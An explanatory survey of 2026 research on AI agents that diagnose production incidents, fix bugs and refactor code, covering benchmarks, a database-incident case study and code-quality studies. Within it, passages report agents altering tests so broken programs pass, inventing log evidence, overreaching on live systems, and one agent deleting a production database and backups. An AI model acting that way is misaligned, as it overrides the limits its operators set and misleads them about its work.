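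When ITBench-AA launched in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% and GPT-5.5 had 46%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* listed GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. GPT-6 Astra used the fewest turns per task, 12.9, but was not among the top three. GPT-6 Astra's 86.7% on RCAtlas came from different incidents, a different harness and a more lenient rule, so the difference between its scores on the two benchmarks doesn't measure how much harder the ITBench-AA incidents are.

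At launch, longer investigations did not produce better scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns. According to Artificial Analysis and IBM, models that investigated too much tended to add symptoms, or the mechanism that had injected the fault, to their lists of causes. Penalizing models for naming the mechanism is debatable, since in a sense it did cause the failure. Bi and colleagues avoided the problem by removing all traces of the injection tools from their recordings.

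### Right answers without proof

Neither rule covers how the agent reached its answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) check this in *Cloud-OpsBench*, using 754 faults they created in two demonstration applications: an online shop with 11 services and a train-booking system with 41. The agent starts from a complaint about the symptom and queries a stored snapshot of the system with 12 diagnostic tools. It then chooses the faulty component and the type of fault from lists of permitted labels, and its answer counts as correct only if both choices are right.

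For each case, the researchers also wrote down which facts would prove the diagnosis. In one example, a service has an address but no pods behind it, because it looks for pods with a label that the existing pods lack. The proof requires fact 1 and either fact 4 or both facts 2 and 3:

1. The service has no pods to send requests to.
2. The service looks for pods labelled `env=production`.
3. The pods do not have that label.
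4. The application's configuration file shows the mismatch directly.

An agent that reports a label mismatch after finding only facts 1 and 2 gives the right answer without looking at the pods' labels.

GPT-5 was right in 68% of cases in each application. In nearly half of those, it had not collected all the necessary facts (33.1% of all online-shop cases and 29.4% of all train-booking cases). To check whether their list of required facts was too demanding, the researchers examined 100 correct but incomplete investigations by three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. In 22, the evidence was ambiguous and the agent had guessed. Only 5 had established the cause in a valid way that the researchers had not listed.

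Guesses like these can succeed because a given symptom usually has the same cause, but acting on one can do harm when the cause is different. In one of the train-booking cases, a service could not reach its database. The agent confirmed that the configured address, on port 34001, refused connections, and correctly reported that the port was wrong. But it never looked up which port the database was using, which was 3306, so it did not yet have the number needed for the fix. A stopped database would also have refused connections, and in that case changing the port would have broken a correct setting and left the database down.

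In another case, the 90th-percentile response time of a product catalogue rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, and the agent blamed a deliberate delay in the code. The code did contain a three-second pause, but the agent had not opened any source files. An agent may check such a diagnosis when it fixes the code, since it has to open the file to edit it, but it can restart a service or change a setting without reading the code.

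The models in this study are well behind those of late 2026. The harness had a large effect on how thoroughly they investigated. With the open model GLM-5.1, a basic loop of reasoning and tool calls produced complete evidence in 68% of the online-shop cases and 38% of the train-booking cases. With the same model, Codex produced complete evidence in 83% and 81%. The share of correct answers rose less, from 81% to 86% for the online shop and from 55% to 67% for train booking. Codex used more than twice as many tokens on the online shop. A team that wants complete evidence more often can therefore get it by paying for longer investigations, at least with some harnesses.

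An agent can also identify the right service but be wrong about how the failure spread from it. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites results from OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark that records the path of each fault. Agents named a correct service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path from cause to symptom only 61.5% of the time. In the paper's own study of 5,000 investigations, reconstructing how a fault travelled between services was harder than listing the services it had reached.

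### How agents reach the wrong answer

The most common theme in studies of wrong answers is that agents confuse where a problem appears with where it starts. Lu and colleagues describe an investigation in which the agent reached the faulty service but never inspected its metrics. It then rechecked the symptom and blamed the service that was showing it. Wang and colleagues saw agents blame the services that reported database errors when the fault was in the database those services shared. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) call this error "confused provenance" and list it among 16 reasoning failures they identified from agents' written investigations.

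A model given very little information may only repeat the symptom in technical language. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 real incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed everything that gave away the cause and asked models to infer it from a title and a short summary. In one incident, customers of Google's cloud services could not attach files to support requests. The model answered that file uploads had failed, probably because of a problem with "the backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes incoming traffic.

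The researchers checked 375 such answers by hand, from GPT-4.1 and two open models. Only 99 (26.4%) were correct, and only 7 of those matched the recorded cause precisely. Of the 276 wrong answers, 84 contained invented facts, 73 had faulty reasoning, and only 16 declined to name a cause. These are old models, and an experienced engineer with no access to the system could hardly have done much better from a summary, so the accuracy figure is weak evidence of what agents can do. The small number of refusals is more worrying, because it means a confident answer did not indicate that the model had enough information.

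The same study shows that a diagnosis can closely match the wording of the recorded cause and still be wrong. Earlier work often scored diagnoses by this similarity, which is therefore a poor measure of correctness. The wrong answer about file uploads scored well because engineers tend to write causes in the form "A failed because of B", and the model had reproduced A.

AI agents can invent evidence even when they have real evidence to consult. Riddell and colleagues found agents citing alerts or log lines that did not exist and treating imagined tool results as real. The agents also settled on one explanation too early and kept to claims after later evidence had contradicted them. They tested open models with 3 to 104 billion parameters, which are weak by current standards, so newer models may well make these mistakes less often. The best model tested got both the component and the type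 of fault right on the first attempt in 31% of cases on a small system and in fewer than 4% on a larger one.

Some errors begin with a badly chosen check. Wang and colleagues found agents that tested a connection on the wrong port and then counted the refusal as a symptom of the incident. They also found agents that failed to notice when something was missing, such as the logs of a service that had stopped. The inventory case was similar, since the clue there was a service that had gone quiet.

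Extra checks can prevent part of this. Lu and colleagues built a prototype that adds two checks to an existing agent, one to keep its claims tied to the evidence and one to verify its conclusion. The share of correct first answers rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points across the agents, models and benchmarks they tested.

### What the tests leave out

In RCAtlas and ITBench-AA, the agent has to name a component or a setting. That is most of the explanation when a network policy is blocking traffic, but when the cause is a bug, naming the service only narrows the search to that service's code. In the PRAXIS experiments, an agent that could not read the code seldom got further than the service's name when the bug was in the service's internal logic. Wang and colleagues planted defects in source code in 98 of their 754 cases and let the agent read the code, but the agent only had to choose a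 label such as "wrong return value" and did not have to identify the line.

The tests also have unusually good telemetry. Bi and colleagues screened 542 recordings and rejected 56 because they found no evidence of the fault, 38 because data were incomplete and 69 because something else was wrong beforehand or nearby. Wang and colleagues gave each case a single fault and kept only cases in which their tools could reveal every fact needed for the proof. Requiring this evidence is sensible, since an agent cannot fairly lose points for missing evidence that does not exist. But production failures may not leave enough evidence, and poor code can be the reason. Such screening would tend to exclude failures in code that discards its errors, like the second version of the discount lookup.

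Riddell and colleagues measured how accurately AI agents diagnosed failures when one kind of telemetry was missing. Without metrics, accuracy at naming the faulty component typically fell by 7 to 15 percentage points. Without logs, accuracy at naming the type of fault fell by as much as 13 points. Code that discards errors causes this same loss of logs. Removing traces often improved the results, apparently because there were so many trace alerts that they obscured more useful signals. Stronger models may cope better with both too little evidence and too much.

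## What an agent needs from its user to fix a bug

In the tests of diagnosis, researchers chose what the agent would see, but in a company that choice falls to the person reporting the bug, who may type only a sentence or two. Agents can fix many bugs from a report that short, but they do badly when nobody tells them what is wrong or when they cannot access the evidence that would explain the failure.

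In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents fix bugs without a description of them. They collected 4,068 real bugs from 100 open-source projects and found, for each project, a past version that contained many of them at once. They gave an agent that version and told it to find and fix every bug. They then used hidden tests from the developers' later fixes to check which of the known bugs it had fixed. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of the known bugs.

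On 20 of the projects, with 684 bugs, the researchers then gave the agents more information:

| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the bugs | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| The exact lines to change | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| The exact lines, with a separate agent for each bug | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| The original bug reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
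| Bug reports and exact lines, with a separate agent for each bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

Sol did far better with the bug reports alone than with the exact lines alone. An agent given only the lines still has to work out what is wrong with them, whereas a report describes the fault and leaves the agent to find the code responsible. Luna, a much cheaper model, came close to Sol when given full information and one bug at a time, so good instructions can make up for much of the difference between models. The 4.8% score may understate how well agents did, because they got no credit for fixing real bugs that were not on the list.

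A user can supply five different things. The table applies them to the online shop whose discount lookup failed after somebody renamed a database field:

| Input | In the shop's case | What agents tend to do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The intended behaviour | Regular customers get their discount, and pay full price if the lookup fails | Infer it from the code, or pick something plausible |
| Evidence of the failure | The database's error messages | Name a cause that fits what they can see |
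| A way to reproduce it | A test that runs the lookup with the renamed field | Sometimes write a fix without reproducing the failure |
| Limits on what may change | Change the lookup and leave the database alone | Change too much, or the wrong thing |
| A signal that the fix worked | Regular customers' bills are right again | Stop when their own tests pass |

### The intended behaviour

A bug report usually contains several of these inputs. Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues tested them separately in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) by taking 65 unusually complete reports and deleting one kind of information at a time. Three models then tried to fix each bug from each version of its report.

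Deleting the suggested fix reduced the odds of success by about a third. Deleting both the fix and the hints about the bug's location reduced them by more than half. If an agent would otherwise fix a bug half the time, its chance of success would fall to about 39% without the suggested fix and about 30% without either. Deleting the steps to reproduce the failure and the statement of expected behaviour made no significant difference.

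The shortened reports still had a summary of the problem and a description of what went wrong, which can convey the intended behaviour without stating it. If a report describes a function crashing on ordinary input, for example, it is clear that the function shouldn't crash. The results therefore don't show that agents can do without knowing what the code should do. A suggested fix also provides this information, along with a person's diagnosis, so it helps partly because someone has already done some of the agent's work. The models were small, such as GPT-5-mini. In a larger set of 441 reports, Bruno and colleagues found that longer reports went with lower odds of success, even after they allowed for the size and difficulty of the fix, so there is no reason to expect that simply writing more will help.

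When a report is vague, an agent can ask questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a model to shorten 500 issue reports, removing details such as code snippets and error messages. Agents worked from the short report alone, the short report plus answers from a simulated user who had the original, or the original. The answers improved every model's results, by up to 74%, but no model did as well as it did with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, at 89% of its full-report result.

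That experiment's prompt required the agents to ask questions. When a prompt only allowed questions, Sonnet 4 asked none on 44% of the vague reports, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any. Later models have varied widely. On incomplete workplace tasks in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The content of the questions matters too. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' study, the Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they could not find there, while DeepSeek-v2 asked about implementation details that a user often could not know.

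An agent can learn much about a program's intended behaviour from its existing code, but most of that information is missing when it builds new software. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 tasks of building new software, based on paid jobs from the freelance site Upwork. Working only from the client's first request, GPT-5.6 Luna produced software that passed all the acceptance tests in 6% of tasks. This rose to 49% when it could question a simulated client and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start, so its questions did not uncover everything it needed. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models, passed 67% after asking questions. A bug fix should depend less on questions, since it starts from a program that already does most of what its users want.

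### Evidence: eight database incidents

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes in detail an agent that had the code but lacked evidence from production. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked on eight database incidents at a large technology company that asked to stay anonymous. The software, about 406,000 lines long, sends marketing messages by WhatsApp, SMS and e-mail. Pinto, who worked there, directed the agent and later reconstructed what it had done from its session transcripts (which include its private reasoning), the code's change history and the release log. The incidents occurred within ten days. The 27 sessions Pinto examined, some from the two weeks before the incidents, contain about 3,000 tool calls.

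The team gave the agent better instructions than many users would. Each substantial change began with a short specification and a failing test, and a second developer had to approve it. The team also kept a folder of notes on the explanations it had already ruled out.

In the development environment, the agent could read every file and run the tests against a local database. In production, it could search some of the logs and inspect the cluster of machines, but it could not query the database, so a person ran the queries it wrote and passed back the results. A database lock stops two transactions (groups of changes that the database applies or discards together) from changing the same row at once. Locks are hard to study this way because one may be released before the person can run the query.

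The incidents divide according to whether the cause depended on concurrency, meaning several processes working at the same time:

| Incident | Concurrency? | Fix commits | First attempt held? | Evidence out of reach | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs ran out of memory | No | 2 | Partly | None | None |
| A summary step waited for its own lock | Yes | 3 | No | Live view of locks | None |
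| An unlocking step failed silently | Yes | 6 | No | Live view of locks | First guess contradicted the code |
| The queue was saved too early | No | 2 | Yes | None | None |
| A campaign vanished from a screen | No | 1 | Yes | None | None |
| Messages went out too slowly | Yes | 0 | No | Live throughput figures | Overlooked a setting in the repository |
| One process deleted rows another was updating | Yes | 5 | No | Which environment it was looking at | Fixed on an old, unrelated cause |
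| A retry after a deadlock lost data | Yes | 3 | No | The full deadlock report | Misunderstood what a rollback undoes |

The agent made 22 fix commits and eventually found the right cause of all eight incidents. But in all five that involved concurrency, it started with a cause or fix that it later withdrew or that a later commit corrected. In the other three, its first diagnosis was right, although its first fix for the memory problem mainly gave the programs more memory and left the wasteful code in place.

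### Six wrong explanations for slow sending

The investigation into slow sending ran from the third day to the ninth. The agent proposed six causes, and each one failed when somebody checked it:

1. The checks that run before each message. They took 0.34 seconds for 100 rows, which was far too little to explain the delay.
2. The scheduler that starts each round of work. Raising its setting made no difference.
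3. The cap on batches per round. The system was getting through two batches, and the cap was three.
4. Rows stuck in the queue because they did not qualify for sending. The runs were finishing normally, with 11,476 messages sent and none waiting.
5. A limit on volume. No active campaign had one.
6. A waiting period for abandoned rows. The agent shortened it, saw no improvement and changed it back.

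The real cause was a cap on a different process, which revisits unfinished work. That process could handle five items per round, but there were more than five when many campaigns were finishing at once. The team raised the cap to eight by changing one line of configuration.

The agent could have read that cap in the repository at any time, but it tried six other explanations first. Pinto counts this as a reasoning error. However, the file only sets the cap at five. It doesn't show that the system keeps reaching the cap, and the agent had no live throughput figures that would have. Measurements ruled out the six explanations, and Pinto records no fix commits for this incident, so the wrong guesses mostly added days of investigation and caused few failed releases, if any.

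### A retry that brought back an old error

A deadlock occurs when two transactions each hold a lock that the other needs. Neither can continue, so the database cancels one of them and writes a report of which locks each transaction held. The company's logging software stored errors in a fixed-length field, which cut the report off after the first process. The complete report was in the database server's log, which the agent could not read.

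Without knowing which transactions had collided, the agent could not remove the cause. It decided to make the program survive deadlocks by trying again. In outline (this is a simplified sketch, not the company's code):

```python
prepare_campaign()            # adds rows to the queue, not yet committed
for attempt in range(3):
    try:
        choose_recipients()
        break
    except DeadlockDetected:
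        db.rollback()         # meant to undo only choose_recipients()
```

A rollback discards everything since the last commit, including the rows that the earlier step had added, but the agent wrote in a code comment that this one was safe because it discarded only the failed step's work. The rollback also invalidated the objects that the program had loaded from the database, so the next attempt to read one raised the same error that the agent had just fixed in another part of the program.

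Five days earlier, the team had made the program commit later, to fix the incident in which the queue was saved too early. That was presumably why the rollback had uncommitted work to destroy. The eventual fix ran each attempt inside a savepoint, a marker within a transaction that lets the database undo later changes and keep earlier ones.

### Missing evidence and bad reasoning

Source code shows which sequences of events are possible, but not which of them happened. An agent can learn from the code that two transactions might lock the same rows in opposite orders, but it needs a record made at the time to tell whether they did so on a particular morning. Unlike the PRAXIS agent that had telemetry but no code, Pinto's agent had the code but little telemetry. To see what was happening when the summary step waited for its own lock, it had to write a small program to report on locks and release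 it into production.

Pinto concludes that access limited the agent more than reasoning did. The table supports a weaker claim, since missing evidence played a part in five incidents and faulty reasoning in four of the same five. Nobody reran the incidents with better access, another model, or a human engineer under the same restrictions. About 79% of the model calls went to an open-weight DeepSeek model that the company encouraged because it was cheap, and about 17% to Claude Opus. Pinto did not trace which model produced which guess. A better model might have been right about how rollbacks work, since the database library's documentation explains it.

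The study also calls for caution because it covers one team and one system, and because Pinto was both a participant and the only person to classify the errors. An AI agent had built the first version of the software, which may have contained more concurrency bugs than usual. But any model would have received the same incomplete deadlock report. Pinto recommends giving agents read-only access to live locks and transactions, along with a recorder that saves deadlock reports in full.

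### What a wrong guess costs

When the evidence is out of reach, the agent may have to release a fix to find out if its explanation is right. Suppose that each fix works with probability *p*, regardless of what came before. The chance that release number *k* is the first to work is (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1) × *p*, and the average works out to:

expected number of releases = 1 ÷ *p*

A release at Pinto's company took about twelve minutes to pass through the automated checks and reach production. The probabilities below are invented, so the results are only illustrative:

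| Chance that each fix works | Expected releases | Expected pipeline time | Chance that three releases are not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 13 minutes | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 24 minutes | 12.5% |
| 25% | 4 | 48 minutes | 42% |

If a piece of evidence raises each release's chance of fixing the bug from 25% to 50%, it saves two releases on average, or 24 minutes. Having a person run a database query to get that evidence is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 24 minutes. Pinto's agent wrote 28 such queries, but 25 of them were for a single incident.

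The actual delay would usually be longer, because the team also has to wait to see whether the failure returns. This system sent most of its messages between nine and noon, so a fix released in the afternoon might not be properly tested until the next day. The assumption that each guess is independent is also too simple. Ruling out one cause should improve the next guess, but an agent that still lacks the decisive evidence may keep guessing badly, and a wrong fix can add a new fault.

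### A way to reproduce the failure

An agent that can reproduce a failure on a test machine can try a fix without releasing it. A reproduction test fails while the bug is present and passes once the bug is fixed. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) describes using such a test to check the fix and keeping it in the codebase to catch the bug if it comes back. Bug reports often don't include a reproduction test. According to *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025), agents that choose their own steps may write a fix without first trying to reproduce the problem.

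Writing the test before the fix helps. The tool in *ReProAgent* (2026) reads a bug report and writes a test that reproduces the bug. A repair system then runs its fixes against the test and revises those that fail. This raised the number of fixed bugs from 99 to 120 out of 300 on one benchmark and from 194 to 226 out of 500 on another. The repair system was weak by current standards, so a modern agent might gain less. Generated tests can also help a team choose among candidate fixes. *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (2025) describes this use for bugs that no existing test had caught.

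Some failures are hard to reproduce on a test machine. Pinto's agent could match the amount of data in production, but not the many processes competing for it or the delays of outside services, and the deadlocks appeared only under those conditions. An agent that misunderstands the bug report may also write a test for what it thinks the bug is, make that test pass, and leave the user's problem unfixed.

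### Limits on what may change

An agent with a correct diagnosis can still change too much. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) planted small faults in working functions, so the smallest possible repair was known in advance. Several leading models, including GPT-5.5, often fixed the fault but rewrote much more of the function than necessary, for example by adding defensive checks or changing nearby behaviour. Prompts and further training both reduced this. Unnecessary edits give reviewers more to read and may break working code. *OmniCode* (2026) lists a worse failure, in which agents alter the tests so that a broken program passes.

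The danger is greater when an agent acts on a live system. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch or rolling back a release. Each task had 32 versions, which differed in how clearly they stated the action, the target and the stakes. The agents ran without asking for permission at each step. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model.

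Naming the exact target made the most difference. When the instruction did so, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and went no further than they should, compared with 8.6% when it used a phrase such as "the old one", which could refer to several things. The agents acted almost as often when the wording placed the operation on a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when the risk was low (65.5%). The models tested were small or older, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models may be more careful. But naming the exact service, file or database takes only a few more words.

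Ji and colleagues also cite news reports of a 2026 incident at a company called PocketOS. An agent working on a task in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system, deleted the company's production database and its backups. Nobody had enforced a limit confining the agent to staging.

### A signal that the fix worked

Agents are worse at planning how to check a change than at finding where to make it. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared agents' plans with lists of points a good plan should include. Claude Code, averaged over six models, covered 79.7% of the points about where to edit, but only 41.6% of those about constraints and validation.

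In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested coding agents on 280 chains of 20 requests, built from the histories of Python projects. The agents weren't told whether their earlier changes were right. On average, the ten agents, including ones using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed every hidden test at the end of 51% of chains. They tended to declare a request finished once their own tests passed, but those tests often had the same gaps as the code. Models asked to judge finished code were right 53% of the time, about as often as a coin toss.

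Even very little outside information helped. When the researchers sent the message "verification failed" after each failed request and allowed one repair attempt, the share of completed chains rose to 59%. With two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of plain rejection. Users who report what they saw go wrong can therefore expect better repairs than users who only say that it still doesn't work. Wrongly rejecting correct code did little harm, because the code still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repairs. However, the extra repairs increased the share of chains in which the agent broke a previously passing test by 3 to 9 percentage points.

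Without such a signal, agents can also undo their own fixes. Lieret and colleagues found 42 runs in which an agent fixed a bug and then reintroduced it with a later edit.

### Instruction files

Many teams try to supply these inputs once for all tasks, in a file that agents read before they start. The file is often named AGENTS.md and typically explains how to build the project, run the tests and follow the team's conventions.

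*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four agents with and without instruction files such as AGENTS.md. Files written by developers raised the success rate slightly and files written by a model lowered it slightly, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both kinds made the work slower and more expensive. The agents generally followed the instructions, which led them to run more tests and explore more of the code, but the files did not work as a guide to the repository. The paper recommends including only specific instructions that the agent could not get from the codebase.

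*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that agents' compliance with instructions was strongly bimodal and differed sharply from one instruction to another, so the average for a whole file is a poor guide to how well agents follow any one rule in it. A team that depends on a particular rule would have to check that rule separately.

### What a stronger model can work out for itself

Better models need less help with anything they can find by searching. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 59.5% of the issues for which it had asked the user which files to change, and 37.9% of the others. Its successor, Sonnet 4, fixed 67.2% and 60.8%. The two groups contained different issues, but the smaller gap is consistent with the newer model being better at finding the files itself. A stronger model might also have avoided some of the errors in Pinto's incidents by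 looking up what a rollback does or finding the cap in the configuration sooner.

A model cannot recover a deadlock report that nobody kept or a decision that nobody wrote down. In the shop, an agent with access to the logs can trace the failure to the renamed field and correct the name. It will also notice that the function charges full price whenever the lookup fails. The owners chose that on purpose, but the code would look the same if a programmer had put in a zero without thinking. An agent could reasonably decide that the overcharging is part of the bug and make the checkout stop instead. Unless a comment or a test shows that the choice was deliberate, the agent has to ask.

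Cases like this may be fairly common. Lieret and colleagues used three models to check whether a reader could infer the correct behaviour for each candidate bug from the repository alone. They ran each model three times and kept only the bugs for which every answer was yes, which ruled out 40% of the candidates. The rule was strict, so some of the rejected bugs were probably clear enough, but all of them were real faults that developers had fixed.

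Readers can learn little from published scores about how agents handle such decisions. *SLR-Eval* (2026) examined the 26 public coding benchmarks on which six leading AI developers reported their models' scores over a year. In 24 of them, each task states the required behaviour in advance, and the documentation for the 26 never describes asking the agent whether the required behaviour is sound.

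## How code quality affects the agents that change the code

An agent that knows what a program should do still has to read and change the existing code. If internal quality no longer matters, agents should do this equally well in tidy and untidy code. In 2026, several research groups tested this by keeping the task the same and varying the code. The tasks were new features, bugs with written reports, and refactorings (reorganising code without changing what it does). None were production failures with unknown causes, so the results are only indirect evidence about diagnosis.

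### The same program, tidy and untidy

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, ran the most direct test. They built six pairs of programs. The two versions in each pair behaved the same, but one had far more of the faults reported by SonarQube, a tool that scans code for poor style and structure. Both authors work for the company that sells SonarQube. For three of the pairs, they had agents make a tidy program untidy by duplicating logic, merging helper functions into the functions that called them and adding dead code. For the other three, agents tidied an untidy program. In one pair, SonarQube found 94 faults in the tidy version and 2,825 in the untidy one.

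The researchers wrote 33 tasks that described only the desired behaviour, and ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten times on each version. The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the tidy versions and 92.1% on the untidy ones, so tidiness made no real difference to its success.

Code quality affected how much work the agent did. On tidy code, the agent used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens, and it returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Most of the reduction came from tasks that spanned several modules. On tasks centred on one very complicated piece of code, the agent used slightly more input tokens in the tidy version.

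Two of the tasks suggest why. BCEL, a library for working with compiled Java programs, had two functions that each contained several hundred lines of separate cases. The tidy version replaced each with a short function that called about ten named helpers. The agent could search for the right helper by name, and it used 35% fewer input tokens. In Genie, a system for launching computing jobs, the clean-up had added helpers around the launch logic without changing that logic. The agent had more functions to look through and used 8% more tokens.

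On individual tasks, the agent used anywhere from 47% fewer input tokens on tidy code to 44% more, so the average is a rough guide. The agent also passed more than 90% of tests on both versions, so the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference in success. Even so, a team that cared only about its token bill could reasonably decide that a 7% saving doesn't justify much tidying.

Other studies also link poor quality to extra work for agents. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 465 agent-written pull requests and found an association between a code-quality score and the number of tokens other agents used to review them. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents worked with instruction files that contained an outdated line. They followed that line to the wrong place in 133 runs, and in 130 of those they still found the right place, mostly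 by searching. They finished the task without correcting the file, so the next agent would have to repeat the search. A team that only tracks whether tasks succeed would not notice this extra work.

### Breaking code while reorganising it

Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, did find a difference in success, at least for smaller models. They measured quality with CodeHealth, which rates a file from 1 to 10 by the number and severity of its "code smells", patterns that tend to make code hard for people to follow, such as deeply nested conditions, overlong functions and duplication. A score of at least 9 counts as healthy. Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, which sells the metric.

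The researchers took 5,000 Python solutions to programming-contest problems, half of them healthy, and asked models to make each one more maintainable. They then used the contest's tests to check whether a model had broken the program. Because of the cost, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code (running the same model) refactored only 1,000 of the files.

| Model | Broke healthy files | Broke unhealthy files | Lower risk on healthy files |
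|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 53.5% | 62.8% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 | 44.3% | 59.4% | 25% |
| GLM 4 | 39.9% | 50.0% | 20% |
| gpt-oss | 35.9% | 47.0% | 24% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.3% | 27.9% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 17% (not significant) |
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% | 27% (not significant) |

For the five open models, which have roughly 20 to 30 billion parameters, the risk of a broken refactoring was 15% to 30% lower on healthy code. The experiment can't settle whether bad code affects the strong models in the last two rows. Their relative reductions in risk are about as large as those for the smaller models, but Claude Code broke only 19 healthy files and 26 unhealthy ones, and with so few failures the experiment could easily miss a real difference. Claude Code also made cautious changes in most files, such as renaming variables and adjusting the layout, which left the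 CodeHealth score unchanged. Its low failure rate therefore doesn't show that it can safely restructure bad code.

Contest solutions are short and written in a hurry, so they are a poor stand-in for a company's software. CodeHealth was also a weak predictor for individual files. Simple decision trees that combined it with file length and the model's uncertainty did only slightly better than guessing.

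If untidy code gives agents trouble, a team might have agents tidy it first. Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) tried this in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, using 24,620 contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. An agent using Qwen3-Coder refactored each file twice, once with only a general instruction to improve maintainability, and once with the same instruction and a tool that listed the file's code smells and CodeHealth score. The agent could consult the tool again after each edit. The researchers counted a refactoring as effective if the program still passed its tests and its CodeHealth score rose.

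The tool raised the share of effective refactorings by 21 to 26 percentage points, depending on the language. The agent mostly renamed things without the tool, but split long functions into shorter ones more often with it. Some of this gain is circular, because the tool gave the agent the same score that the researchers used to judge its work. The larger edits also broke more programs, so the share that passed their tests fell by 2.3 to 8.6 percentage points. The agent used three to five times as many tokens with the tool.

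The tool helped most on files that were already fairly good. Below a score of about 4.9 in C++, 5.9 in Java and 7.1 in Python, the agent with the tool broke so many programs that the agent with the general instruction produced more effective refactorings. These thresholds are rough, since few files scored that low. The agent also couldn't run the tests, which would have caught many of these failures. Still, an ambitious clean-up is most likely to break a team's worst code, which is the code the team would most like to hand over to an agent.

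### Building on code that an agent wrote

A team that stops reading its code will mostly be asking agents to build on the work of other agents. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* measures what this costs, using a two-step procedure called CodeThread:

1. The researchers take a project with a known issue and delete the bodies of the functions involved, leaving their names and parameters. An agent rewrites the functions from a description. The researchers keep its version only if it passes the project's existing tests and does not already solve the issue.
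2. An agent then works on the issue twice, starting once from the original human code and once from the agent's version. The same tests decide in both cases whether it has succeeded.

The researchers drew 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks and tested four models. The table covers the tasks for which all four models had produced an acceptable first version. It gives the change in resolve rate (the share of issues solved), in percentage points, when the agent built on agent code instead of human code:

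| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on agent-written code in twelve of the sixteen comparisons. The FeatBench row covers only 16 tasks, so Sonnet's gain there amounts to one task and GPT-5's loss to two. Across the benchmarks, the average drop was 4.05 points for bug fixes, 6.25 for new features and 8.21 for refactoring.

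In 454 cases, an agent solved the issue from one starting point but not from the other. In 64.3% of these, it succeeded from the human code. The researchers ran each combination only once, and agents are inconsistent, so chance alone would produce many split results, but it should divide them about evenly between the two starting points.

The researchers then tested which properties of the code predicted which starting point would do better. Four standard measures of complexity and length, applied to the first piece of code, did not predict this. But when the agent's version included a change to input validation or error handling, the odds that only the human code led to a solution were 1.83 times as high. A language model labelled these changes, and the researchers confirmed 48 of the 50 labels they checked by hand.

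An invented example from the online shop shows how this can happen. The original function returns the number of items in stock:

```python
def stock_level(code):
    return inventory[code]
```

An agent that has to rewrite it might produce this:

```python
def stock_level(code):
    return inventory.get(code, 0)
```

Both versions give the same answer for every product the shop sells. For a mistyped product code, the first raises an error and the second returns zero. Each is a single line with no branches, so a measure of complexity will rate them about the same. Then someone complains that popular items stay sold out because nobody reorders them, and a second agent adds a fix:

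```python
def restock(codes):
    for code in codes:
        if stock_level(code) == 0:
            order_from_supplier(code)
```

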